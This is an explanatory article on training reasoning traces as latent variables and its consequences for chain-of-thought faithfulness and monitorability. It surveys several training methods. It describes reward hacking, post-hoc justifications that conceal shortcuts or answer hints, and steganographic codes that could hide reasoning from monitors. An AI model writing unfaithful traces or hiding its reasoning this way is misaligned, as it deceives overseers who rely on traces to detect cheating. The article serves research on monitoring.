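# Training reasoning traces as latent variables, and what it means for chain-of-thought faithfulness

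## What it means to train reasoning as a hidden variable

In chain-of-thought reasoning, a large language model writes out intermediate steps before it gives its final answer. This intermediate text is called a chain of thought, a scratchpad, a rationale or, more neutrally, a reasoning trace. Models solve many mathematical and logical problems more accurately with a trace than without one, and developers now routinely train "reasoning models" to write long traces. Because the traces are mostly ordinary language, people also read them. A user may want to check a solution, while safety researchers look for signs that a model is about to cheat on a task or deceive its overseers.

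How a developer trains a model to write traces partly determines what a reader can learn from them. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects worked solutions and trains the model to reproduce them. These solutions are expensive to produce, and nobody has them for the hardest problems, so many methods need only questions with known answers. The model writes its own trace, a program checks the final answer but not the trace, and training makes traces that end in correct answers more likely.

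*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, compares such traces to the numerical activations inside a neural network. Training shapes both only through what they contribute to a well-rewarded answer. A latent, or hidden, variable is a quantity that belongs to a probability model but does not appear in the data. The trace is a latent variable because the training data contain only the question and the answer.

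### The trace inside the probability of an answer

Write x for the question, z for the trace and y for the correct answer. The model gives each trace a probability p(z|x) of following the question. Once the question and a trace are both in its context, it gives the correct answer a probability p(y|z,x). The probability of reaching the correct answer by any route is the sum over all traces the model might write:

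p(y|x) = Σ_z p(z|x) p(y|z,x)

This sum is the marginal likelihood. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (Phan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2023) presents TRICE, a training method that maximizes the logarithm of this likelihood and averages over rationales that reach the right answer.

Two distributions over traces matter in what follows. The prior, p(z|x), describes what the model writes when it knows only the question. The posterior describes which traces are plausible given that the answer came out right, and Bayes' rule supplies it:

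p(z|x,y) = p(z|x) p(y|z,x) / p(y|x)

The posterior is the prior reweighted by how often each trace succeeds, so a trace that the model rarely writes can still have most of the posterior probability if the common traces almost always fail.

The gradient of log p(y|x), the direction in which to move the model's parameters, is the sum of two terms, averaged over the posterior: the gradient of log p(z|x) and the gradient of log p(y|z,x). The first term makes successful traces more likely. The second improves the prediction of the answer from the question and trace, whether the useful information is in the question or in the trace.

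Phan and colleagues mostly avoid that second term by reading the answer off the end of the trace. If the trace ends with "The answer is (a)", the answer is (a), so p(y|z,x) is either 0 or 1. They consider this appropriate because a good rationale should leave no ambiguity about the answer. But this makes the closing line part of z, and a model may have determined that line from the question alone before writing any steps. Formally, the answer then depends entirely on the trace, even if the reasoning steps had no effect on the closing line.

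Outcome-only reinforcement learning starts from a different vocabulary and arrives almost at the same place. The model earns a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. (Where a program does the checking, the usual name is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.) The expected reward on a question is 1 × p(y|x) + 0 × (1 − p(y|x)), which is simply p(y|x). By the chain rule,

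∇p(y|x) = p(y|x) ∇log p(y|x)

so on any single question the two methods push the model in the same direction. They differ in how much each question counts. Take one question that the model answers correctly 1% of the time and another that it answers correctly half the time. Relative to plain expected reward, the log-likelihood multiplies the gradient on the hard question by 100 and on the easier one by 2.

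*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the relationship exact. With p short for p(y|x), the log-likelihood expands into the series

log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …]

and expected-reward training keeps only the leading term. In code the gap is a matter of one denominator. Draw N traces, of which K succeed, and add up the gradients of the successful ones. Dividing by N gives the reinforcement learning gradient, while dividing by K approaches the likelihood gradient as N grows. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the algorithm behind many reasoning models, compares each reward with the average of its group and divides by the group's standard deviation. For 0/1 rewards that standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so the question with 1% success gets a weight of about 10, between the other two methods.

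Many training runs also contain an anchor. The KL penalty (after Kullback and Leibler) charges the model for moving its output distribution π away from that of a fixed reference model π₀, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The charge is a weight β times the average, over traces the new model writes, of log(π(z|x)/π₀(z|x)). Maximising reward minus this charge has a known solution:

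π(z|x) ∝ π₀(z|x) exp(r(z)/β)

where r(z) is the reward that trace z earns. *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) uses the relation in reverse and treats β log(π/π₀) as the reward implicit in a trained model. If the reward is log p(y|z,x) and β is 1, the solution is exactly the posterior under the starting model. A smaller β raises the likelihood to the power 1/β, so success counts for more and the starting model for less.

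### Faithful, legible, monitorable

None of these formulas contains a term for honesty, so it has to be defined separately. Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace reflects what produced the answer. The usual wording comes from Jacovi and Goldberg, who say a faithful explanation "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". Legibility is the degree to which a reader can follow the trace, whether or not it is faithful. Monitorability is the degree to which an observer can predict a specified behaviour of the model, such as cheating on a test, from the trace.

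A trace can easily have some of these three properties without the others. A model may recall an answer from memory and then write a tidy derivation of it, which is legible but unfaithful. Another may depend on every symbol of a private shorthand that no one else can read. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) sorts monitoring failures along similar lines: the trace may omit the information, contain it in a form that readers cannot easily understand, or state it clearly and the monitor still gets it wrong. Some definitions of faithfulness are stricter. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) requires the stated reasoning to be procedurally correct as well as causally relevant and complete. On that definition, a model that follows a fallacy and reports it accurately is not faithful. An accurate report of a fallacy is still valuable for monitoring, so the looser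 definition fits better here.

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, break the looser notion into three requirements that a researcher can measure.

- **Sufficiency:** the trace determines the answer. The entropy H(y|z), which is the uncertainty about the model's answer that remains for someone who has read only the trace, should be low.
- **Completeness:** nothing relevant bypasses the trace. Once the trace is known, the question should add almost no information about the answer, or in symbols I(x;y|z) ≈ 0.
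- **Necessity:** changing the trace changes the answer.

A trace of irrelevant remarks that ends with "so the answer is 12" is sufficient. It is not necessary if the model had already determined 12 from the question and would answer 12 after any other remarks. A trace can also be necessary but incomplete, if it omits a remark in the prompt that influenced the answer without passing through the trace. Only necessity requires an experiment, which is to alter the trace and see whether the answer changes.

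Most later tests derive from two introduced in 2023. One is the hint test, due to Turpin and colleagues, which plants a direct route to the answer and checks whether the trace mentions it. As Barez and colleagues describe it, the experimenters biased multiple-choice prompts, for example by ordering the options so that the correct choice was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern, and their traces never mentioned it. When the bias pointed to a wrong option, the models wrote detailed justifications of that option, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. Later versions insert an explicit hint such as "the answer is C" and count how often the trace mentions the hint's influence. Among reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces did so about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%. The test provides clear evidence about the planted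 influence but none about influences the experimenter did not think of.

The truncation test checks whether a model needs its trace to reach its answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues cut traces off after each sentence, asked a 175-billion-parameter model to answer from the fragment, and recorded how often that answer matched the one after the full trace. If the answer is already fixed early on, the model doesn't need the rest of the trace. The trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions. A second test, which inserted a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there, ranked the tasks almost identically. A changed answer shows that the model uses its trace, but not that it uses the trace in the sense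 a human reader would take from it.

Researchers have since turned these ideas into numerical scores that can follow a model through a whole training run.

### Two traces for one question

To see how the training objective affects honest and dishonest traces, suppose a model can respond to a question in three ways. With probability 0.2 it writes trace A, in which it works out the problem and reports the steps it relied on. With probability 0.1 it writes trace B, in which it gets the answer from a shortcut and adds steps it didn't use. With the remaining probability of 0.7 it writes traces that always lead to a wrong answer. We assume that training can change the probability of each trace independently, but not how reliably each trace leads to the correct answer.

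Suppose A and B both give the right answer every time. A posterior update, which in this setting is one round of the classical expectation-maximisation algorithm, replaces the table with the posterior. The probabilities of the wrong traces drop to zero, while those of A and B grow by the same factor, from 0.2 and 0.1 to two thirds and one third. Further rounds change nothing. The odds of A to B stay at 2:1, so training removes the errors but keeps the starting model's ratio of honest to dishonest traces.

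Now suppose A succeeds 90% of the time, because long honest arithmetic sometimes contains mistakes, and B succeeds 99% of the time. Each round multiplies the odds for A by 0.90/0.99, which is the same as dividing them by 1.1. B overtakes A in the eighth round. After 50 rounds the odds are 2/1.1⁵⁰, or about 0.017, and B holds about 98% of the probability. The honest trace has nearly disappeared only because it was nine percentage points less reliable. If it had been the more reliable trace, the same process would have eliminated the shortcut.

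A KL penalty toward the starting model stops this process partway. With log p(y|z,x) as the reward and a penalty weight of 0.1, the probability of A is proportional to 0.2 × 0.90¹⁰ and that of B to 0.1 × 0.99¹⁰. A therefore keeps about 44%, the same as after ten posterior updates. With a plain 0/1 reward and the same penalty, A keeps about 45%. Under the log-likelihood reward, a weight above roughly 0.14 would keep A more likely than B. The penalty favors A only because A was more common in the starting model, and it would have favored B if B had been more common.

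Actual reinforcement learning does not compute posteriors. It takes gradient steps, and these treat ties differently. In a softmax table each trace has an adjustable score η, and its probability is proportional to e^η. The policy gradient changes each score at the rate

dη/dt = π(z) × (reward of z − average reward)

where π(z) is the trace's current probability. If A and B are equally good, they have the same advantage over the average, but the model samples A twice as often, so A's score rises twice as fast. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, proved the general result. Components with less than the best reward vanish in the long run, and among equally good ones any initial lead strictly widens. In the example, with the wrong traces sharing a single score, the odds of 2:1 have grown to about 5:1 by the time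 the model succeeds 90% of the time, and to about 14:1 at 99%.

| Training rule | A's share, both always right | A's share, A right 90% and B 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 67% | 67% |
| One posterior update | 67% | 65% |
| Fifty posterior updates | 67% | 2% |
| Log-likelihood reward, KL weight 0.1 | 67% | 44% |
| Policy gradient on a softmax table | 93% at 99% success | rises at first, then falls towards 0% |

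The table shows each trace's share of the combined probability of A and B. The last entry arises because the gradient depends on a trace's frequency as well as its reward. At the start, A's score rises at a rate of 0.124 and B's at only 0.071, although B is the better trace. As average success approaches 90%, A's advantage shrinks to zero and B takes over.

*Toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, published in 2026 by the research group Geodesic, describes a similar competition between two strategies. One performs a task properly and succeeds 80% of the time, and the other exploits a flaw in the scoring and always succeeds. If the exploit is rare enough at the start, training settles on the proper strategy and stays there for a while, then turns sharply towards the exploit if it goes on long enough. With small batches, runs from identical starting points can also end in different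 places, depending on which strategy happened to be sampled in the first few steps.

Geodesic states that such models prove nothing about language models, and the softmax result depends on the choice of parameters. In a real network, all traces share the same weights, so training on one question changes the traces for every other. There is some evidence that the results carry over to small language models. Barzdukas and colleagues fine-tuned small models to behave as a mixture of two characters. In one version, one character reasoned in English, answered questions with label A correctly and refused those with label B, while the other reasoned in Chinese and did the reverse. Reinforcement learning on either label worsened performance on the other. This is what one would expect if the reward, which checked only answers, had selected a whole character, including its language.

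### Where readable language has to come from

The marginal likelihood, the expected reward and the policy gradient depend on a trace only through its probability and success rate, not its meaning. If every word in A were replaced with a secret code, and the coded version had the same probability and success rate, every number in the example would stay the same. So if a trained model still writes readable and honest prose, the cause lies outside the reward. The three candidates are the prior, the anchor that holds the model near the prior, and the task's own need for written steps.

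The prior is strong. Before any reinforcement learning, a language model has learned from an enormous body of human text, and its first traces resemble human explanations. The prior can also affect later training in ways that the starting score does not reveal. The AI company Reflection rewrote the reasoning traces in its fine-tuning data for conversation to be more concise and less formulaic (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). The model's initial score on conversational quality did not change, but it then rose much faster under the same reinforcement learning recipe.

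Whether a habit inherited from the prior survives training depends on which other traits it occurs with. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived a formula for this, which is the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Each output has a score s for some trait and a ratio ω, its probability after a training step divided by its probability before. If the trait can be read off the output, its average score changes by exactly the covariance of ω and s. A trait spreads if the outputs that have it gain probability, even if the reward function doesn't include it.

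The formula is an identity, so the open question was whether anyone could estimate it from samples of a real model. Soubki and colleagues trained a half-billion-parameter model on arithmetic questions that included a user's suggested answer, and rewarded it only for correctness. Their estimates closely tracked the change in how far wrong suggestions swayed the model. Plain English is a trait in this sense, so it will spread if traces in plain English succeed more often than the alternatives and decline if they succeed less often.

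The third candidate, a need for written steps, comes from the architecture of most current models. A Transformer passes each token (a word or piece of a word) through a fixed number of layers, and information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. The model can carry a result from a late layer back to an early one only by writing it as a token and reading it in again. Korbak and colleagues conclude that any sufficiently long chain of sequential steps must pass through the trace at some point. The trace must then contain useful information, but a person may not be able to decode it, and the argument doesn't cover problems that the model can solve without writing. The results of Lanham and colleagues partly fit this account. On ARC Easy, where the model scored 96% with or without a trace, truncating the trace hardly mattered, while on AQuA the trace raised accuracy from 28% to 43% and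 truncation mattered most. LogiQA, a set of logic questions, is an exception, because the trace added one point of accuracy, yet the answers depended on it more than they did on any other task except AQuA.

Two rival expectations follow. The first is that reasoning traces may drift away from legible English if developers scale up outcome-based reinforcement learning, because nothing in the reward keeps them legible. Korbak and colleagues point out that in earlier training, nearly all the pressure on a model came from text that humans had written or judged, which is not true of outcome-based reinforcement learning.

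Sullivan and Koller (2026) formalize this worry in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*. They define drift as the average KL divergence between human language and the model's output, and a training run as any sequence of models whose expected reward never falls. They prove that such a run can drift without limit, whereas the fixed dataset in supervised fine-tuning limits how far a model can drift. The theorem shows only that unlimited drift is possible, and Sullivan and Koller say that rewarding outcomes does not cause drift. Their definition of a training run also does not include a KL penalty.

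They also prove that any cap on drift caps the achievable reward. This is weaker than a direct trade-off between performance and readable prose, because a perfect model puts all its probability on the correct answer, which alone makes their measure of drift infinite, even if every trace stays in flawless English. They concede that the divergence can come entirely from the answers, but argue that on a problem humans get wrong, a human-looking trace followed by a correct answer must have changed its meaning. That is a fair point about faithfulness, but it leaves open whether the traces stay legible.

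Their experiments suggest when drift happens. They trained three small models on grade-school mathematics, by supervised fine-tuning and by reinforcement learning, and had other models guess each answer from part of the trace with the question removed. For Llama and Gemma, which could barely do the task beforehand, the traces from reinforcement learning were harder to follow than those from fine-tuning. For Qwen, which already solved much of it and mainly had to learn to stop after answering, there was almost no difference. The experiments cover only one dataset and three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and guessing an answer from a trace tests whether the trace contains enough information at least as much as whether it is readable. The pattern still fits the example. Training only has to reweight good traces if they are already common in the prior. Otherwise it has to find new ones,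 which need not be in good English.

The other expectation is that honest prose survives because it is useful. Pretraining has taught the model to compute with human language, hard problems force it to write down intermediate results, and the easiest way to do so may be the one it already knows. Korbak and colleagues express this hope in the same paper as the worry. They believe that, on sufficiently difficult tasks, models of 2025 used the trace as working memory and people could by default understand it. On this view, traces should stay informative on tasks that require them and become unreliable first on easy problems, which the model can solve without them. The drift view predicts the most trouble on difficult problems that are new to the model, which are also the problems developers most want to train on.

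## Rewarding a trace by how likely it makes the answer

A program can check a number or a multiple-choice letter, but not most of the answers people want. *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of chemical equations, which can be written in too many formats for a rule to check reliably. If developers have reference answers, they can train without a checker by using the model to score its own traces. They place the reference answer after the trace and use the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to that answer, log p(y|z,x), as the reward.

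The reward is also finer-grained than a 0/1 correctness check. Raising the probability of the right answer from 1% to 10% increases a trace's reward, even though the model would still usually answer wrongly.

### A lower bound with two terms

The sum in the marginal likelihood has far too many terms to compute. Variational inference replaces the sum with a quantity that needs only samples. Let q(z) be any distribution that writes traces, called the sampler here. Multiplying and dividing by q(z) changes nothing:

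log p(y|x) = log Σ_z q(z) · [p(z|x) p(y|z,x) / q(z)]

The right-hand side is the logarithm of an average over the sampler's traces. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms, so

log p(y|x) ≥ E_q[log p(y|z,x)] − KL(q(z) ‖ p(z|x))

This is the variational lower bound. The gap between its two sides is the KL divergence from q to the posterior over traces, so the bound is exact only if the sampler produces each trace with its posterior probability.

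The first term rewards any text after which the reference answer is likely. That includes a correct derivation, but also the answer alone or a phrase that happens to cue it. The second term penalises text that the model would rarely write from the question alone. This keeps the sampler's prose close to the model's ordinary prose and discourages it from stating the answer abruptly. But the penalty depends only on how probable the words were, so it cannot distinguish a sound derivation from a lucky guess.

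Suppose the answer to a hard question is a whole number between 0 and 999. The model finds a sound derivation once in a million attempts. It writes plausible but empty working once in ten attempts, ending in an arbitrary number that is right one time in a thousand. These lucky traces, with empty working and the right answer, therefore have a probability of 1 in 10,000, a hundred times that of sound ones. Both kinds end in the right answer, so the posterior keeps this ratio, and a perfect posterior sampler would write empty working 99% of the time. On an easier question, where a fifth of all attempts are sound and lucky traces are equally likely as before, sound traces would outnumber lucky ones by 2,000 to 1.

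Outcome-only reinforcement learning pulls the model towards the same posterior, but how strongly it pulls depends on the question. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends this comparison to rejection-sampling fine-tuning, in which the developer samples many traces and trains on those that reach the correct answer. If the model's current accuracy on a question is p, the pull is weighted by p for rejection sampling and plain reinforcement learning, by √(p/(1 − p)) for GRPO, and by 1 for the log-likelihood.

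| Current accuracy on the question | Rejection sampling and plain RL | GRPO | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 3 | 1 |

Zhou and colleagues regard the preference for easy questions as a defect. It may well be one for accuracy, but its effect on the honesty of traces is mixed. Successful traces on easy questions are mostly sound, but the model may be able to answer those questions without a trace. The log-likelihood shifts effort to hard questions, where written steps matter more but lucky traces can dominate the posterior. Zhou and colleagues also show that if the reward includes a bonus for correct formatting, the bonus dominates on hard questions, because well-formatted outputs are common there and right answers are not. The model then learns to produce text that has the form of a solution.

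### Samplers that see only the question

Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models*, trained a sampler to match the posterior directly. "Amortizing" means doing the expensive inference once, during training, so that the sampler can then write a trace in a single pass. They used generative flow networks, a family of methods that train a model to produce each text with probability proportional to a score. Their score was the probability that the frozen starting model gave to the trace and the right answer together. On reasoning tasks, the sampler saw only the question, and the answer was used only to compute the score.

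The model was GPT-J, with six billion parameters and access to a simple calculator. On sums with four numbers it reached 75% accuracy, against 20% after supervised fine-tuning and 14% after PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that maximises the score instead of matching it. Training started from a pool of traces that included fifty worked examples. Without those examples, accuracy on the same sums was 6%.

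In the example traces, the score tracked good reasoning poorly. For 8 + 7 + 2 + 7, the model trained with PPO repeated the sum, which had a log score of −2.39, while the correct step-by-step working had a log score of −11.72. Hu and colleagues explain that language models give high probability to repetition, and they say their own method avoids this problem by matching the whole distribution. But a sampler that matched this score perfectly would write the repetition about 11,000 times as often as the correct working. The good traces are therefore probably due in large part to the fifty examples and an imperfect fit.

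A second task was to classify sentences from a film-review dataset as objective or subjective. The trace was a phrase of at most five tokens that completed "This review is ...", and with 50 labelled examples the method classified 88% of sentences correctly. For objective sentences the most common phrase was "about a factual event", which is a reasonable explanation. For subjective ones the two most common, at 26% each, were "about a movie review" and "about the movie experience". The first is easy to read but explains almost nothing, because it fits almost any sentence in the dataset, and the sampler also produced it for 7% of the objective sentences. Either the phrase worked as a cue for the label, or the model took the label from the sentence and the phrase made no difference. Hu and colleagues did not remove or swap the phrases to find out which.

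Chen, Feng and colleagues (2024) dropped the separate sampler in *Language Models are Hidden Reasoners*. In their method, LaTRO (latent reasoning optimization), the model being trained writes 16 traces for each question and scores them with its own log p(y|z,x), minus a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. Each update makes traces with above-average scores more likely and also trains the model, with ordinary supervised learning, to predict the reference answer from the question and the trace.

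LaTRO raised the accuracy of three models with up to eight billion parameters by an average of 12.5 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The average gain on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, was one point. Chen and colleagues picked the checkpoint with the best test accuracy, which inflates these figures somewhat.

LaTRO's prompt doesn't contain the answer, so the model cannot copy it into the trace. The weak point is the supervised step, which can teach the model to answer directly from the question, because the question stays in view. If the model gets good enough at this, every trace scores about equally well, so there are no above-average traces left to reinforce and only the penalties still shape the text. The trace would remain readable, because the starting model's traces were, but the answer would no longer depend on it. Chen and colleagues found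 that, before training, correct answers were much more probable with a trace than without one. They do not report the same comparison after training, which would have shown whether the model had become better at answering without the trace.

They also trained a version with a 200-token limit and a penalty for unfinished traces. It lost much less accuracy under that limit than the standard version, and they conclude that LaTRO can teach a model to condense its reasoning. The shorter traces could contain less padding, or the model could be doing more of the reasoning without writing it down. A truncation test could help distinguish between these explanations.

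Several later methods, including JEPO, VeriFree and RLPR, keep LaTRO's question-only sampling and change the reward. JEPO, which Wen and colleagues call JLB, uses the log-probability without LaTRO's KL penalty. VeriFree uses the plain probability, and RLPR averages the probabilities of the answer's tokens so that long answers are not at a disadvantage. Wen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with LaTRO and each of these three methods on the same questions, and compared only accuracy. Averaged over nine benchmarks, the starting model scored 37.8%, LaTRO 44.7%, and the other three between 46.5% and 47.9%.

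### Showing the sampler the answer

On a hard question, a sampler given only the question may generate hundreds of traces without producing a useful one. STaR, a method from 2022, addressed this by giving the model the correct answer as a hint whenever it failed and asking for a rationale that led to that answer. The variational bound justifies using the answer this way, because q can be any distribution, including one conditioned on the answer. The posterior also depends on the answer, so a sampler given the answer can in principle approximate it much more closely.

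A sampler that sees the answer can write a justification instead of a derivation, because it can choose the right method without a reason for choosing it. The model that people will use is then trained to write similar text without seeing the answer. If it has no other way to find the right method, it will guess, and its accuracy will suffer. But it may also learn to work out the answer within its layers and write a justification around it. Its accuracy then rises, but the trace doesn't show how it reached the answer, and accuracy benchmarks can't detect the problem.

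Zhou and colleagues use a separate sampler, q(z|x,y′), where y′ is the answer hint. It writes K traces for each question, and each trace gets the weight

ρ = [p(z|x) / q(z|x,y′)] × (chance of a correct answer after z)

divided by the sum of the K weights. The final model then trains on the weighted traces. Averaging over several traces inside the logarithm also gives a tighter bound, which approaches the true log-likelihood as K grows.

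The method has two defences against traces that give the answer away. The first is to train the sampler with the forward KL divergence, KL(posterior ‖ q). Maximising the bound would instead fit q by the reverse divergence, KL(q ‖ posterior), which is an average over the sampler's own traces. Zhou and colleagues switched to the forward divergence after pilot runs behaved unexpectedly, because they were concerned that the sampler would leak answer tokens into the trace. In the forward version, the question-only model generates the traces, the successful ones receive more weight, and the sampler learns to reproduce them with the hint in view. The sampler therefore imitates text that was generated without access to the answer.

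The other defence is the ratio in ρ, which should shrink the weight of any trace that would be implausible without the hint. In practice this defence is weak, because the ratio varies enormously over thousands of tokens and Zhou and colleagues therefore replace it with its geometric mean per token. Suppose a trace of 5,000 tokens contains one sentence that gives the answer away, and the question-only model assigns that sentence a probability e²⁰ times (about 500 million times) lower than the sampler does. The exact ratio would shrink the trace's weight by that factor, effectively removing the trace, whereas the geometric mean shrinks it by 0.4%.

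One of the two prompts for the sampler instructs it to "methodically reverse-engineer the logical steps" from the correct answer, and to include verification, error correction and reassessment of earlier conclusions. A sampler that follows these instructions will describe false starts and discoveries that never happened.

The training data were about 17,000 mathematics and programming problems with traces from two existing reasoning models. Starting from Qwen3-4B-Base, the method averaged 55.7% on five mathematics benchmarks, against 51.4% for supervised fine-tuning on the same data. The average was only 48.2% when the question-only model wrote the additional traces instead of the answer-aware sampler, so the gain depended on the hint. Replacing the answer checker with token probabilities made little difference, giving an average of 55.2%. The benefit thus comes from the traces whose faithfulness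 is most in doubt. These traces may contain better reasoning on hard problems or more convincing justifications, and the accuracy figures are consistent with both.

### Does coupling remove the hazard?

Wen and colleagues object to both kinds of sampler. They argue that answer-aware samplers create a mismatch between training and use. The reverse KL penalty keeps such a sampler away from text that is improbable under the question-only model, but it does not make the sampler cover everything that model tends to write, so some of the traces the model will produce in use may get no training. Question-only samplers avoid this problem, but they are inefficient on hard questions and suffer from what Wen and colleagues call incoherence between trace and answer, where a correct trace can get a low reward because it leads to an answer worded differently from the reference.

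Their solution, CoVRL (coupled variational reinforcement learning), uses one model with two prompt layouts. In one the model reasons and then answers, and in the other the answer comes first and the reasoning follows. Training picks a layout at random for each example. The objective treats every token as if it came from an even mixture of the two:

p′(z_t) = ½ p(z_t | x, earlier tokens) + ½ q(z_t | x, y, earlier tokens)

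Each trace came from only one of the distributions in the mixture p′, and importance weights correct for this. The mixture then replaces q in the variational bound.

With this method, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 50.2% on the nine benchmarks, 2.3 points above the best earlier method, and three other Qwen models gained 5 to 14 points over their starting scores. When the weight of the KL penalty was cut to 0.1, training became unstable and the average fell to 27.4%, about ten points below its score before this training. Drawing 90% of traces with the answer visible worked better than drawing 10% that way, and an even split worked best.

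Coupling deals with the inefficiency and reduces the mismatch, since the model trains half the time under the conditions of actual use. The incoherence is less serious for a reader of traces. The simplest way for a trace to make the reference wording likely is to state the answer in that wording, which raises the reward but has no bearing on how the model reached the answer.

The hazard remains because about half of the traces are still generated with the answer given. The KL term can bring the two distributions together by making the answer-aware text more like what the model would write unaided, or by making the unaided text more like a justification. Wen and colleagues want information to flow from the answer-aware distribution to the question-only one, so the second effect is part of the design. They report that the KL loss fell steadily during training, but either effect would lower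 it.

The penalty may also teach the model to hide its use of the answer. A remark such as "since the answer is 24, the next step must be to add 7" is an honest account of reasoning that uses the answer, but the penalty discourages it because a writer who had seen only the question would almost never produce it. Training therefore favours traces that use the answer but read as if the writer had never seen it, which is unfaithful by the standard of the hint test. In Zhou and colleagues' method, the sampler is a separate model, and only its text reaches the final model. CoVRL uses the same weights for both, so the model that people use has itself practised writing such traces, though under a different prompt layout. It is an open question whether the habit carries over to ordinary prompts, such as those in which a user suggests an answer.

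### What would have to be measured

None of the four papers tested faithfulness. Variational Reasoning offers only accuracy as evidence, and LaTRO offers accuracy and some sample responses. Hu and colleagues provide the most useful evidence about content, with the phrases and scores above, but they did not intervene on any trace.

Wen and colleagues evaluated the reasoning itself by having three language models rate traces from before and after training on 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice benchmark. The models rated factuality, validity, coherence and usefulness from 1 to 5, and every rating rose, by between 0.04 and 0.37 points. This is some evidence that the traces did not become less readable or less correct, but a skilful justification written after the fact would also score well on all four criteria. The evaluation also does not isolate the effect of showing the sampler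 the answer, because it compared the trained model with the untrained one rather than with a model trained by a question-only method.

More precise checks of each step would not close this gap, because every step of a trace can be true even if the model never used any of them. *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (Kim, Falet and colleagues, 2025), for example, keeps the trace fixed and treats the correctness of each step as the hidden variable. It searches for the true and false labels that, together with the known answer, are most probable under the model. On a synthetic logic benchmark it labelled 91% to 96% of steps correctly, while methods that prompted the model to judge the steps labelled at most 69% correctly. This approach could show whether answer-aware training introduces false steps.

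An informative experiment would train the same model on the same questions in three ways: with a question-only sampler, with an answer-aware one, and with both coupled. It would then compare the traces on questions that all three models answer equally well, because a more accurate model may need its trace less. Three measurements would bear directly on the hazard:

- the probability of the right answer with an empty trace, before and after training, which shows how much the direct route has grown;
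- the point in the trace at which truncation no longer changes the answer;
- how often the trace mentions a hint that changed the answer.

If answer-aware training teaches a model to justify answers, the model should do better with an empty trace than a question-only model does, settle on its answers earlier and mention fewer of the hints it follows. If the training mainly helps the model find good derivations of hard results, its answers should depend on the trace at least as much as the question-only model's do.

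## Markovian training: answering from the trace with the question removed

In most of the methods so far, the question stays in the model's context while it predicts the answer, so the model can use the question directly and ignore the trace. *Reasoning as Compression* (2026) points out that this breaks any theory in which the trace is the only channel between question and answer, and proposes a theory that allows for both channels. In *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (2024; current version published at ICLR 2026), Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues instead removed the direct channel. Their model reads the question, writes a trace of limited length, and then has to predict the answer with only the trace in its context.

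The name comes from Markov processes, in which the future depends only on the present state. Here, the trace serves as the present state. The same transformer writes the trace and then, in a context without the question, predicts the answer from it. In the notation used so far, p(y|z) replaces p(y|z,x). This satisfies the completeness requirement of Jia and colleagues by construction, because once the trace is fixed, the question can't change the answer.

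### The reward and the loss

The reward for a trace z is

r(z) = ln p(y|z) − ln p₀(y|z₀)

where p₀ is the frozen starting model and z₀ is a trace that it wrote for the same question. A positive reward means that the trained model, reading its own trace, gives the right answer a higher probability than the untrained model does.

Each training batch contains several traces for one question and a single z₀. Training standardises the rewards within the batch, as GRPO does, to give each trace an advantage A. The second term of the reward is the same for every trace in the batch, so standardising cancels it. The comparison with the untrained model therefore measures progress but does not affect which traces the training reinforces.

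The loss for each trace has three terms:

L = −A · ln p(z|x) − A + 0.1 · KL(p(z|x) ‖ p₀(z|x))

In the first term, A is a fixed number, so minimising the loss makes better-than-average traces more likely. In the second term, the gradient flows through ln p(y|z), which trains the model to predict the right answer from the trace. The third term is the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model's traces.

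The second term resembles the supervised step in LaTRO, where the model could learn to answer directly from the question. Here the question is removed, so the model can only learn to make better use of the trace. But the writer and reader share weights and train together, so they could still, in principle, develop a private code that hides the answer in the wording of an innocent-looking trace. This is called steganography.

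### What the restriction costs

Viteri and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B in this way, along with a comparison model that still had the question in its context when answering. Traces could be up to 50 tokens long on ARC-Challenge and SVAMP (simple arithmetic word problems), 100 on GSM8K, and 150 on MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects) and on sums of fifteen numbers.

| Task | Starting model | Trained, question visible | Trained, question removed |
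|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.6% | 63.3% | 57.1% |
| ARC-Challenge | 36.1% | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| MMLU | 21.4% | 68.7% | 55.5% |
| SVAMP | 18.0% | 43.3% | 42.3% |
| Sums of fifteen numbers | 1.0% | 97.0% | 98.0% |

Only the gaps on GSM8K and MMLU are larger than the error margins, and both depend on the training setup. Without the second loss term, the restricted model reached 62.2% on GSM8K, but its score on the sums fell to 81%. A version without normalisation reached 62.8% on MMLU. One likely reason for the lower MMLU score is that an option letter means nothing without the options, so the trace has to either restate them, which takes up much of the 150 tokens, or simply name the letter. A milder approach hides the question only during weight updates and leaves it in view when people use the model.

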